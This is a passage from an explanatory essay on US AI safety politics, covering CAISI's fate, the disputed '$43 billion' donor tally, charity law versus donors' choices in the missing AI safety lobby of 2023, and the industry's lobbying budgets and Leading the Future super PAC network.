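The Trump administration kept the AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up inside NIST to test advanced models, but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Goldman (2026) reported in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that CAISI had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Congress approved up to $10 million in January 2026 to expand it. But the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out that CAISI still has no statute of its own, and it relies on companies to cooperate.

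In May 2026 Trump was about to sign an order on testing advanced models. Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find and exploit security flaws, had alarmed his officials. He postponed the signing while technology executives were already travelling to the ceremony. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had been central to talking him out of it. Access to the president can evidently be very powerful on its own, and here the industry had it.

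Trump did later sign an order that set up a voluntary system for sharing models before release. According to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, the order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cyber defence agency, and only a consulting role to NIST. Horizon was by then recruiting for a new fellowship to place AI experts in Trump's government.

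Working inside government therefore left some trained people and a testing centre, which a later administration found useful after a new model frightened it, but the legal duty on companies to report their safety tests did not last.

### How opponents used the story

Republicans started using the story well before the revocation. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* describes a dispute over a possible grant to RAND, in which House lawmakers warned NIST to hold AI safety researchers to its normal scientific standards. In 2024 Cruz questioned four agencies about staff paid from outside government. He presented this as an investigation of Big Tech in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, which named Moskovitz. He also asked the Justice Department to investigate a British AI governance centre as a possible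 foreign agent.

People can use such ties loosely, as the case of Benjamin Buchanan shows. While in the White House, Matheny brought in Buchanan from CSET, and Buchanan later helped design limits on chip exports to China. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary, but that the federal government reimbursed it every month. Buchanan said he had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. The Examiner cautioned that his links to CSET did not mean CSET's donors had dictated his views, since donors often choose people who already agree with them.

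In 2025 this view became a reason to raise campaign money. Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, who run the industry-backed super PAC network Leading the Future, told the Wall Street Journal that "a vast force" was trying to slow AI down and that their group would counter it. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* quotes the remark. Leading the Future had launched with more than $100 million, months before safety advocates had any super PAC.

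By 2025, critics attributed a different purpose to the network. In 2023, critics in Politico's reporting had suspected it of protecting OpenAI and Anthropic from competition. Two years later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was helping to fund the campaign against it.

Attacks on effective altruism continued through 2026. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration blamed the movement for spreading AI "doom", while critics called this a distraction from the public's own growing worries. In October, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) alleged a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown.

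### What the $43 billion counts

The largest figure comes from *The $43 Billion Machine*, a late April 2026 report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group. According to its executive summary, a small network of effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic had already deployed $5.9 billion and pledged another $37.8 billion.

The pledges make up 86% of the total, and nobody has spent that money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculates that Anthropic's seven co-founders would give away the same amount if they kept a promise to donate 80% of their wealth. The calculation assumes that each owns about 1.8% of the company and that Anthropic goes public at its valuation at the time.

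7 × $5.4 billion = $37.8 billion

The founders promised to give the money away, which does not commit it to AI policy, let alone to elections.

Of the $5.9 billion that donors have supposedly deployed, $3.9 billion is Coefficient Giving's grants. That is roughly everything the organisation has ever given away, so it includes large sums for malaria prevention and other global health work. Tristan Williams's rough estimate for AI safety advocacy was about $20 million a year.

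The summary also reports $611 million in political donations, 99.8% of them to Democrats. This is about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, but in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence*, Buzzetti described the whole $5.9 billion as support for "Democrats and left-wing causes". He also applied the 99.8% to a different group, the founders, board members and employees of Anthropic. The New York Post instead reported that the $611 million went to candidates, dark-money groups and AI safety organisations. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the passage and calls it deceptive. If 99.8% did go to Democrats, at most $1.2 million was left for anyone else.

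Moskovitz gave $135 million of the $611 million. His donations included $20 million to help defeat Trump in 2016, when AI was hardly an election issue. The other donors in the summary include Sam Bankman-Fried, whose best-known super PAC campaigned on pandemics, and Reid Hoffman, an early backer of OpenAI. The total shows that some rich people with links to effective altruism or Anthropic gave heavily to Democrats, but not how much anyone spent to elect candidates because of their views on AI safety.

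### How far this contradicts the missing lobby

Safety advocates clearly had influence in 2023. Excluding RAND's biosecurity grant, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures gave RAND and Horizon $17.3 million that year, more than 120 times the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's total spending. Lobbying registrations leave out most of what safety funders were doing in Washington.

Alstott's email also weakens Green-Lowe's claim that advocates had no concrete policy to offer when Congress became interested. Two days earlier, Luke Muehlhauser had described all twelve of his policy ideas, including licensing, as not yet detailed enough to implement. Either Alstott's plan fell short of that standard, or Muehlhauser, a leading grantmaker, did not know about a detailed proposal from a think tank his organisation was funding that month. Alstott was also asking people to keep the plan off the internet,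 which would have made a public campaign for it hard to run.

Access produced much less in Congress than at the White House. Blumenthal had a Horizon fellow and a licensing framework, but Congress passed no licensing law. In 2024 Politico reported that industry lobbyists had gained the upper hand, in a loose campaign that included IBM, Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz. Representative Ted Lieu, who had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out, now co-chaired the House task force on AI and wanted to know exactly what harm a law would prevent.

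Lieu's question is a problem for both sides of the argument. Fellows and think tanks are meant to explain threats to legislators, so his doubts suggest that the inside network was not doing this well enough. More lobbyists might have answered him better, or they might have had no better answer.

The two views conflict much less than their supporters suggest. Safety advocates had real influence over an executive order and good access to several important Senate offices, but they had very few people whose job was to ask members of Congress for their votes, and no campaign organisation to help the members who agreed with them.

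## Whether charity law or donors' choices caused the gap

Hardly anyone asked members of Congress to vote for AI safety in 2023, although the cause had several very rich donors. One explanation is that most of their money was already in charities and foundations, which by law cannot campaign in elections and can do little lobbying. The other is that the donors could have paid for lobbyists but preferred to spend the money on other things. Tax filings help distinguish between these explanations, because the largest donors had their own advocacy nonprofit, which had to report its grants.

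### Money that cannot reach a lobbying group

Money given in three common ways goes almost entirely to charities. Private foundations in effect cannot pay for lobbying. A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying in and later recommends who should receive the money, but most of these funds pay out only to other charities. Employers that match their staff's donations usually match only gifts to charities.

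One circulating estimate is that these three channels put about 38% of American giving out of reach of advocacy nonprofits. That share is plausible. Fortune (2023), citing the National Philanthropic Trust, reported that donor-advised funds alone received more than a quarter of US giving in 2022, so foundations and matching schemes would have to account for only about another 12 percentage points. But such a total can easily count the same dollar twice, once when it enters a fund and again when it leaves. It also includes gifts to churches, hospitals and universities, and much of that money would never have paid for lobbying on any subject. Nor is all of the money out of reach, since a foundation can still support a charity that lobbies within its own limit.

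For AI safety, the locked share was probably well above 38%, because a few very rich people supplied most of the money and the very rich tend to use these vehicles. Fortune reported that Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Jack Dorsey and Mark Zuckerberg each put between $700 million and $15 billion into their own foundations or donor-advised funds in 2021. Good Ventures, which supplied most of the money Open Philanthropy directed, is also a private foundation, according to its *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023.

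The law can produce a gap like this without anyone intending it. Foundations must pay out a minimum each year, but donor-advised funds do not have to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations*. A donor can therefore take the deduction long before choosing a cause, and by then the money can no longer fund lobbying. Moskovitz and Tuna, for example, were almost certainly not deciding against an AI lobby when they set up Good Ventures in 2011.

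Smaller donors mostly faced no tax penalty. Bloomberg Government's *Do Tax Rules Still Favor Charity Over Social Welfare Donations?* points out that most taxpayers claim the standard deduction, so they generally lose nothing by giving to an advocacy nonprofit instead of a charity. The penalty may also be smaller than it looks for the very largest donors, because the law limits how much of their income they can deduct in a year. If they keep exceeding that limit, they may never get to deduct the excess. Whether this applied to Moskovitz and Tuna can't be confirmed without their tax returns, which are private.

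### The Open Philanthropy Action Fund

Moskovitz and Tuna could pay for lobbying without drawing on their foundation, because they also had an advocacy nonprofit, the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. It dated from 2016 and had the same Palo Alto address as Good Ventures. In 2023 Tuna was its president and Moskovitz a director. ProPublica's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* shows that it spent $55.3 million in 2022, $77.5 million in 2023 and $58.6 million in 2024. Intellispect, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax data, reproduces the 2022 filing, under which grantees may use the money for "direct or grassroots lobbying".

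The fund had also done political work before. According to InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund (OPAF)*, the fund gave $2 million in 2018 and 2019 to Real Justice PAC, a committee concerned with criminal justice. In 2021 it hired lobbyists for the first time, paying one firm $110,000 to press for federal spending on pandemic prevention and engaging another on rapid COVID-19 tests.

Kindora, a database of funders, itemises the fund's grants to American organisations. The main causes were these.

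| Cause | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | $11.5 million | $6.4 million |
| Malnutrition | $7.7 million | $0.2 million |
| Housing | $6.0 million | $0.2 million |
| Immigration | $1.8 million | None listed |
| Alcohol policy | $1.5 million | $1.7 million |
| AI | $1.4 million | $3.8 million |
| Animal welfare and plant-based food | $0.6 million | $3.5 million |

The 2024 column covers all 29 of that year's grants, while the 2023 column covers only the 21 largest of 38. The yearly totals in Grantable's *Open Philanthropy Action Fund* imply that the other 17 were worth about $1.6 million together. AI's share of 2023 grant money was therefore between 4% and about 9%, the higher figure assuming that all 17 smaller grants went to AI. In 2024 its share was 23%.

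For 2022, Intellispect lists only six of the 31 recipients, two of which worked on AI. A safety group at the University of California, Los Angeles, got $24,978, and a research group that ran alignment hackathons got $89,000. The criminal justice group that was the fund's largest grantee in 2023 and 2024 received $6.25 million in 2022. The fund also pays foreign organisations, individuals and contractors, so none of these lists covers everything it spent.

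Very little of the AI money in 2023 was for anything like lobbying.

| Recipient of an AI grant in 2023 | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $404,546 | Building a community of people in AI safety |
| Federation of American Scientists | $400,000 | Policy change in response to advances in AI |
| IFP Action | $341,660 | AI policy |
| Leap Laboratories | $230,000 | Safety research |

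The two policy grants come to $741,660, and either may have paid for some lobbying. But none of the three groups that had registered lobbyists for catastrophic AI risk that year is on the list, though a grant of less than about $199,000 to one of them could be among the 17 small ones. In 2024 the fund gave $2.9 million, more than three-quarters of its AI total, to Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group on AI.

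Moskovitz and Tuna's fund did pay for political advocacy on other issues. In 2023, the year of the pause letter, it gave $580,000 to an advocacy group to oppose the EATS Act, a bill in Congress that would have limited states' power to set standards for farm products from elsewhere. Its $11.5 million for criminal justice was more than 80 times the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's total spending that year. An office the size of the Center for AI Policy in 2025, at $1.6 million a year, would have taken 2% of what Moskovitz and Tuna's fund spent in 2023.

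The donors also gave up any tax deductions they could have claimed, in order to support work on prisons, housing and malnutrition. Contributions to the fund came to $77.7 million in 2023, and deducting that sum could have saved up to $29 million in tax.

The legal explanation therefore fails for the field's biggest donors, at least as a reason for having no lobby at all, but that doesn't mean they refused to fund one. Grantmakers need organisations to fund, and in the spring of 2023 neither the Center for AI Policy nor the Center for AI Safety Action Fund existed. Congress also had few AI bills to lobby on. Still, the donors' own fund had hired lobbyists on pandemics two years earlier without waiting for a grantee. It was also paying lobbyists in 2026. Legis1, a political news service, found two reports for the second quarter, each disclosing $110,000 in spending with the same Washington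 firm, though neither names a subject.

### Lobbying allowances that charities left unused

Charities could spend some tax-deductible donations on lobbying, and ordinary charities do. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Policy Philanthropy and Its Key Role in Civil Society* (2022) gives the example of an advocacy day for early childhood at a state capitol. Among AI safety charities, the Future of Life Institute is the one whose lobbying is easiest to compare with its allowance. That allowance would have been about $950,000 in 2023 if the institute had opted in to the spending test and its overall spending had stayed at the 2021 level.

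The institute has paid the law firm Dentons an average of about $40,000 a quarter. A full year at that rate comes to $160,000, or 17% of the allowance, and Dentons seems to have worked for only about half of 2023. To use the rest, the institute would have needed to spend nearly $800,000 a year on its other firm and its own staff's lobbying, and nothing in the public record suggests it spent that much. The comparison is rough, because the institute's budget may have changed and the tax rules count more than payments to outside firms. But the shortfall is so large that better figures probably wouldn't bring spending up to the allowance.

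Some charities had lobbying allowances they did not want to use. A charity that spent $11.8 million, the amount Good Ventures gave Horizon in 2023, could put $740,000 into lobbying. But Horizon says it does not promote particular policies, so a higher limit would have made no difference to it. Many charities in the field did research or training and had no wish to lobby, so adding up every charity's allowance would overstate the amount available for lobbying.

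A few funders were stricter than the law required. One AI safety activist has described getting money through Manifund, an online funding platform. Its original contract allowed only charitable activities, although Manifund could legally fund some lobbying. Manifund eventually drew up a different contract, but another applicant might have taken the first as final. This sort of caution is partly a matter of law and partly a matter of choice, and it is hard to measure because nobody records the proposals it discouraged.

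### Reputation and party politics at Good Ventures

The best-known account of why Good Ventures held back comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong. In a podcast interview, he said that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could support. According to Habryka, a project's risk to Moskovitz's reputation had to be obviously low, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

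Habryka was not a neutral observer, because Lightcone had lost access to Good Ventures' money and he thinks Open Philanthropy's overall effect on the world is bad. The interviewers called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and sent a written response instead.

Parts of his account have better support. In mid-2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly grants, and would not enter new ones in the near term. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, confirmed that this was Good Ventures' decision and not his organisation's. Moskovitz then discussed his reasons at length online and objected when people reduced them to public relations. He wrote that each area also used up energy, attention and political influence, which were "more finite than capital".

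Two of his examples came from politics. In 2019 he and Tuna had funded a group that later supported Chesa Boudin, San Francisco's controversial district attorney. The grant was for unrelated work and Moskovitz had not even voted for Boudin, but he said that people in the city still held it against them. He also described the couple's national political work in 2024 as "a stressful side hustle" and was anxious about retribution for it. These experiences gave him an understandable reason to avoid another political fight. But in the same exchange he said that AI safety deserved more of his attention. The areas in which grantees reported losing funding were mostly subjects such as insect welfare and the moral status of AI systems, and nobody in the discussion listed AI lobbying among them.

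| Claim | Who supports it | When it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures narrowed what it would fund | Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy both confirm it | From mid-2024 |
| Concern for reputation was the main reason | Habryka; Moskovitz called this too narrow | From mid-2023 or early 2024 |
| Good Ventures avoided some right-of-centre AI advocacy | Muehlhauser confirms it | From an unknown date before the end of 2024 |
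| Conservative AI policy work lost a lot of money as a result | Habryka; Muehlhauser disagrees | 2024 |
| Good Ventures became more open to such work | Open Philanthropy announced it | From October 2025 |

The dates count against this explanation for 2023. By Habryka's own account, Good Ventures had previously turned down almost nothing that Open Philanthropy recommended. If so, it would very likely have approved a lobbying office proposed in early 2023, and it was Open Philanthropy's staff who decided not to propose one.

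Muehlhauser's explanation of their priorities also points to donors' choices as the cause. He wrote in late 2024 that they were very uncertain about how large the risks from AI were and what would reduce them. He said they had therefore spent most of the money on training people and basic research, and less on groups campaigning for specific measures. He had given much the same reason four years earlier, so his explanation fits 2023 better than Habryka's does.

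Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy "some time ago" that Good Ventures was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI advocacy. He said the limits were fuzzy and much narrower than critics claimed. Good Ventures still paid for work with Republicans, including work by Horizon's fellows, and Open Philanthropy sent conservative proposals to other donors, who had millions and perhaps tens of millions of dollars available. He thought good proposals were scarcer than money.

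Habryka doubted that other donors could make up the difference, and estimated that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was wrong, especially for his own team, and Habryka accepted that the share might be lower in AI policy. The figure was certainly too high a year later. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025, more than twice as much as in 2024. For that to be only 5%, the organisation would have needed to direct $4 billion in one year, about as much as in its entire history. Good Ventures' preferences mattered more in the earlier years, when other donors gave less.

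Reluctance to fund conservative groups could have done real damage in 2023, because Republicans held the House and no AI bill could become law without them. But the phrase "some time ago" doesn't establish that the limit already existed in 2023. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, and described the change as fairly small.

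### What other donors could have paid for

Jaan Tallinn's support for the Center for AI Policy and other advocacy groups shows that a willing donor could fund a lobbying group under the existing rules. Lightspeed Grants, which distributed money from Tallinn, gave the Center its first funding. Habryka, who helped run Lightspeed, says he meant it to attract more large donors, but that Open Philanthropy declined to pay for its development and discouraged him from working on it. Moskovitz replied that he too wanted more funders in the field, and accepted "a good deal of responsibility" for time lost. By Habryka's account, Open Philanthropy's choices also limited how many other funders could make different ones. Separately, the collapse of FTX made a second large funder less likely.

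Federal law does, however, bar foreign nationals from funding American election campaigns, and Tallinn is Estonian. The same ban would apply to Vitalik Buterin, the Russian-born Canadian co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, unless he had permanent residence in the United States. The Future of Life Institute's wealth came from Buterin. *Longtermist Funders*, an online overview by EA Crux Project, values his gift at $665 million.

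The institute is the clearest case of charity law limiting lobbying. Once the money was inside a charity, the institute could spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, or 0.2% of the $537 million it held at the end of 2021. That would have paid for about six people at the Center for AI Policy's cost per employee. The institute could also have supported other charities with their own lobbying allowances, but it could not have used half a billion dollars to build a lobby to match Meta's. If Buterin had instead given 1% of the money to an advocacy nonprofit, that would have been enough to run the Center for four years, though few people would have suggested this in 2021.

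Small donors could also have helped, and with more than money. *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* says that a later group, the Secure AI Project, is keen on gifts of any size because they would show a broader base of support. Congressional offices had asked the Center for AI Policy whom it represented, and a long list of American donors would have been part of an answer.

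### How much each cause explains

Charity law explains much of why safety research was so much larger than lobbying. It made research the default use for money that donors had already put into charities and foundations, and it limited what the Future of Life Institute could do with the largest endowment in the field. But it can't explain why there was no small, well-prepared office in Washington, which would have cost $1 million or $2 million a year. Moskovitz and Tuna had a legal entity that could have funded one, and they spent tens of millions of dollars through it on other causes in 2023.

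Charity law explains even less of the gap in campaign money. Moskovitz had been giving to Democrats from his own fortune since at least 2016, and he could legally have used it to start an AI super PAC. By 2026, under the same rules, safety advocates had built an advocacy nonprofit, Public First Action, which was passing money to super PACs, according to Transformer.

A shortage of money doesn't explain the gap well either. Longterm Wiki's summary of Open Philanthropy's report on 2023 mentions a 50% fall in assets, but also more than $750 million in grants and a doubling of staff to about 110.

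Donors' choices were therefore the main cause of the lack of lobbying groups and nearly the whole cause of the lack of campaign groups, at least among American donors. In the spring of 2023, donors seem to have held back more because they were unsure which policies to support and had no one ready to run a lobby than because of Moskovitz's reputation. Reputation and party politics probably mattered more in 2024 and 2025, when the Center for AI Policy was unable to find funding.

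Open Philanthropy's internal files from 2022 and 2023 could show that this judgement is wrong. If staff proposed an AI lobby and Good Ventures refused, then Habryka is right about the cause, but it began earlier than he says. If staff rejected applicants, the decision was theirs, and if nobody applied, the field lacked founders. The date Good Ventures first mentioned its limits on right-of-centre work would show whether those limits affected 2023. The lobbying schedules in the charities' 2023 tax returns would replace the estimate above with real figures and show which charities had opted in to the spending test.

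## What the AI industry built in 2024 and 2025

By the spring of 2024, less than a year after the new safety groups began registering lobbyists, a much better-funded campaign was under way in Washington. According to Politico, it included IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, several AI start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. They argued that AI was mainly a business opportunity, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

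### A change of mood in Congress

Representative Ted Lieu, who had called for regulation in 2023, is the best-known example of the change. A year later he asked what harm a law would prevent, though he also told Politico that "maybe we should be scared" of the most advanced models.

Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the House task force on AI, spoke with IBM and its allies for months. He then called licences for advanced AI "the wrong path" and said more of his colleagues doubted that such models were very dangerous. Senator Todd Young, one of Chuck Schumer's partners on AI legislation, thought people grew more comfortable with the government's existing steps as they learned about the technology.

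Politico credited the lobbying for this shift. That is plausible for Obernolte, given how long the companies had been talking to him. It is harder to tell what moved Lieu, because another year of public use of the models without a disaster could also have changed his mind. Craig Albright of the Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, also told ABC News that lobbyists were "pushing on an open door" because members of Congress wanted to learn.

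Neither Obernolte nor Lieu ended up opposing all AI law. Obernolte later co-wrote the 2026 draft that would have copied the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, and Lieu was still resisting attempts to override state laws without replacing them. The 2024 campaign seems to have done the most damage to licensing, the boldest proposal on the safety side and the one with the fewest committed supporters.

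In July 2024, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz announced that their firm would treat technology policy as a political cause. In *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), they called bad government policy the biggest threat to start-ups and said American technological supremacy was as important as any other political issue. Their firm was already fighting SB 1047, the California AI safety bill. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the firm, found that the firm paid one Sacramento lobbying company $129,750 over 2023 and 2024 to work against the bill. The Center for AI Policy spent about that much in a month at its largest.

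### Lobbying budgets from 2023 to 2025

Federal disclosures show how quickly the specialist AI companies increased their lobbying, although they still spent far less than Meta in 2025.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $19.3 million | $24.4 million | $26.3 million |
| Nvidia | About $0.6 million | $0.64 million | $4.95 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $0.95 million | $1.7 million | About $3.6 million |
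| Anthropic | $0.21 million | $0.72 million | $3.13 million |
| OpenAI | $0.26 million | $1.8 million | $2.99 million |

The 2023 figures for Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz, and the 2024 figure for Andreessen Horowitz, come from Axios' *2024 tech lobbying in review* (2025). Most of the other figures come from Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics. It published its 2025 totals in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*.

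Two of the entries were calculated by subtraction. Issue One gives Nvidia's spending since December 2022 as $6.19 million, and subtracting 2024 and 2025 leaves about $600,000 for 2023. The Revolving Door Project puts Andreessen Horowitz's spending from 2023 to 2025 at $6.24 million, and subtracting the first two years leaves about $3.6 million for 2025.

Anthropic's figures for 2024 and 2025 are the sum of its own quarterly reports, which the website Legilist reproduces. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives the 2023 figure and a three-year total of just over $5.1 million. The table's figures total $4.06 million, probably because the Examiner also counted payments to outside firms. OpenAI's 2023 figure may also exclude such payments, since it is lower than the $380,000 that the Center for AI Policy reported.

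None of this changes the pattern. Meta was already spending heavily in 2023, and its spending grew by about a third. The other four companies' combined spending rose from about $2 million to nearly $15 million, and most of that increase came in 2025, not in the year when the public first became alarmed.

The number of lobbyists working on AI rose before the money did. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts 1,332 federal lobbyists who worked on AI at least once in 2022, 2,210 in 2023, 3,101 in 2024 and 3,570 in 2025, by which time they were more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. Their number grew by 66% in 2023, 40% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, so the fastest hiring or reassignment of lobbyists to AI came in 2023, when safety advocates had almost none.

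Of the 299 lobbyists Green-Lowe counted for four companies in 2024, 126 worked for Amazon, 90 for Alphabet, 65 for Meta and 18 for OpenAI. OpenAI had reported only three in 2023, according to OpenSecrets' *Behind the AI boom* (2025). A reader of Green-Lowe's series objected that not all of these lobbyists were opponents, since several at one outside firm had worked for both OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in 2024. Green-Lowe agreed that a headcount is a poor measure of influence.

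Lobbying spending kept growing in 2026. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $226,000 Per Day* found a 10% rise in the first half of the year across eleven companies and their trade associations. Meta spent another $5.9 million between July and September, as Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*.

### How much of it concerned AI safety

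Probably only a small part of Meta's $26 million went to lobbying on AI. The disclosures do not split spending by subject, so the AI share is a guess. In late 2025 Meta was lobbying on children's online safety and chip exports as well as AI rules, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026). In 2024 Congress debated privacy and a children's safety bill that passed the Senate 91 to 3 but died in the House. Minkin, in *Big Tech Cozies Up to New Administration*, quotes an Issue One colleague who blames technology companies' money for that defeat. Meta would have needed a large Washington office even if nobody had worried about AI catastrophe.

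The specialist companies also lobby on issues other than AI. OpenAI listed cloud infrastructure, cybersecurity and copyright alongside AI in its *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026) for the end of 2025, and OpenSecrets links OpenAI's hiring of lobbyists to the boom in data centres. Andreessen Horowitz lobbies on cryptocurrency. Readers can now infer little even from the word "AI" in a filing. The head of one lobbying firm told Bloomberg Government that "there is no such thing as an AI client" because every client had some AI in its business.

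The five companies also disagreed about safety law, so their combined lobbying spending does not measure opposition to it. In 2025 OpenAI and Google supported a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate struck out by 99 to 1. Anthropic lobbied against the ban with arguments that most safety advocates shared, and it spent $3.13 million on lobbying that year, more than OpenAI did.

### The crypto industry's super PAC

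Besides lobbying, the AI industry took up a newer method from the cryptocurrency industry, election spending through super PACs. That industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, $47 million of it from Andreessen Horowitz.

Fairshake worked through two affiliates, Defend American Jobs for Republicans and Protect Progress for Democrats. It spent much of its money supporting friendly candidates who were likely to win anyway, and the rest attacking a few opponents. The support earned goodwill from future members of Congress, whichever party controlled it. It also produced a long list of victories, which made the few attacks more frightening to other politicians. A senator with no strong opinion about crypto had nothing to lose by being friendly, and might avoid millions of dollars of hostile advertising in the next race.

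The advertisements seldom mentioned crypto, since few voters choose a candidate because of it. An advertisement about another weakness could defeat a critic of the industry just as well, and politicians would still know who had paid for it.

Fairshake appeared to get results. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) notes that a major law on stablecoins (digital tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar) passed after the 2024 elections, and that a second crypto bill made good progress. But a president who favoured crypto took office at the same time, so these results cannot be attributed to campaign money alone.

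AI is also less obscure than stablecoins. Issue One cites polling in which about 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if these slowed development. A super PAC that leaves AI out of its advertisements can't stop its opponents from raising the subject in theirs.

### Leading the Future

The network launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in commitments, weeks after the Senate voted against the ban on state laws. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that the network meant to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. It shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed, a project that tracks political spending by technology companies. It also copied Fairshake's division by party.

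| Part of the network | What it does | Must it name its donors? |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lead super PAC, which raises money and passes some of it on | Yes |
| Think Big | Super PAC for Democratic candidates | Yes |
| American Mission | Super PAC for Republican candidates | Yes |
| Build American AI | Advocacy nonprofit, which can lobby and advertise on issues | No |

The leaders also come from both parties. Zac Moffatt founded a Republican consulting firm, and Josh Vlasto was once Schumer's press secretary. In the first three months of 2026, the lead committee sent $5 million each to its Democratic and Republican arms and $3 million to a state committee in Florida, as Axios reported in *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

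Its small group of known donors includes Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. Early reports named OpenAI as a backer, but later lists name the Brockmans instead.

The announced totals are much larger than the sums in election filings. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but its super PACs reported $50.8 million for that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). They took in another $25 million by the end of March 2026, when the announced total was above $140 million.

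$50.8 million + $25 million = $75.8 million

So at least $64 million of the announced money did not appear in the super PACs' reports. Some of it may have been promises that donors had not yet paid. Some may have gone to Build American AI, in which case outsiders cannot check the figure.

Most of the reported money came from one venture capital firm and its founders rather than from the AI industry as a whole. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $12.5 million each in 2025, and they and their firm gave all of the $25 million in early 2026, which together makes $50 million, or two-thirds of the total. (The Revolving Door Project credits the firm with $50 million and Andreessen with a further $25 million, but those figures may well overlap.) The firm first registered for federal lobbying in 2023, and within three years it was the main source of money for one of the largest political networks in the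 country.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a broader estimate of more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies, executives and investors before the 2026 midterms. That total includes money from both sides, because it counts donations from Anthropic, which had given $20 million to the opposing network.

### One federal rulebook

Leading the Future wants a single national framework for AI that would override stricter state laws. A serious argument for this is that an AI model works the same way in every state, and a start-up with ten employees can't easily follow fifty different sets of rules. Andreessen wrote in November 2025 that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer".

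Critics answer that Congress had no national framework to offer. Under the ban that failed in 2025, states would have lost federal broadband money if they enforced their own AI rules during the next ten years, as Minkin describes in *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*. The ban included no federal rules to replace them. Anthropic opposed it because it thought the country could not wait for Congress to act.

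The network denies opposing all state laws, and its record is mixed. In New York, Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and others lobbied to narrow an AI safety bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and secured weaker reporting duties and smaller penalties, closer to California's. Leading the Future then supported the final law, while spending about $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written the stronger version. In Illinois, Build American AI endorsed a similar bill that another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz criticised. The journalist Ian Krietzberg suspected the firm of hedging its bets.

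The industry seems to be campaigning for the lightest rules it can get, and the same ones in every state, rather than against all regulation. Safety advocates could accept some of those rules. The Bores race was a warning about asking for more, and Molly White, the researcher who runs Citation Needed, thought that was its purpose. She said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* that whichever side won would use its victories to threaten other candidates.

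That race was also unusual because an early advertisement against Bores directly attacked state AI laws. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) found the following February that, in general, the network's advertisements hardly mentioned AI.

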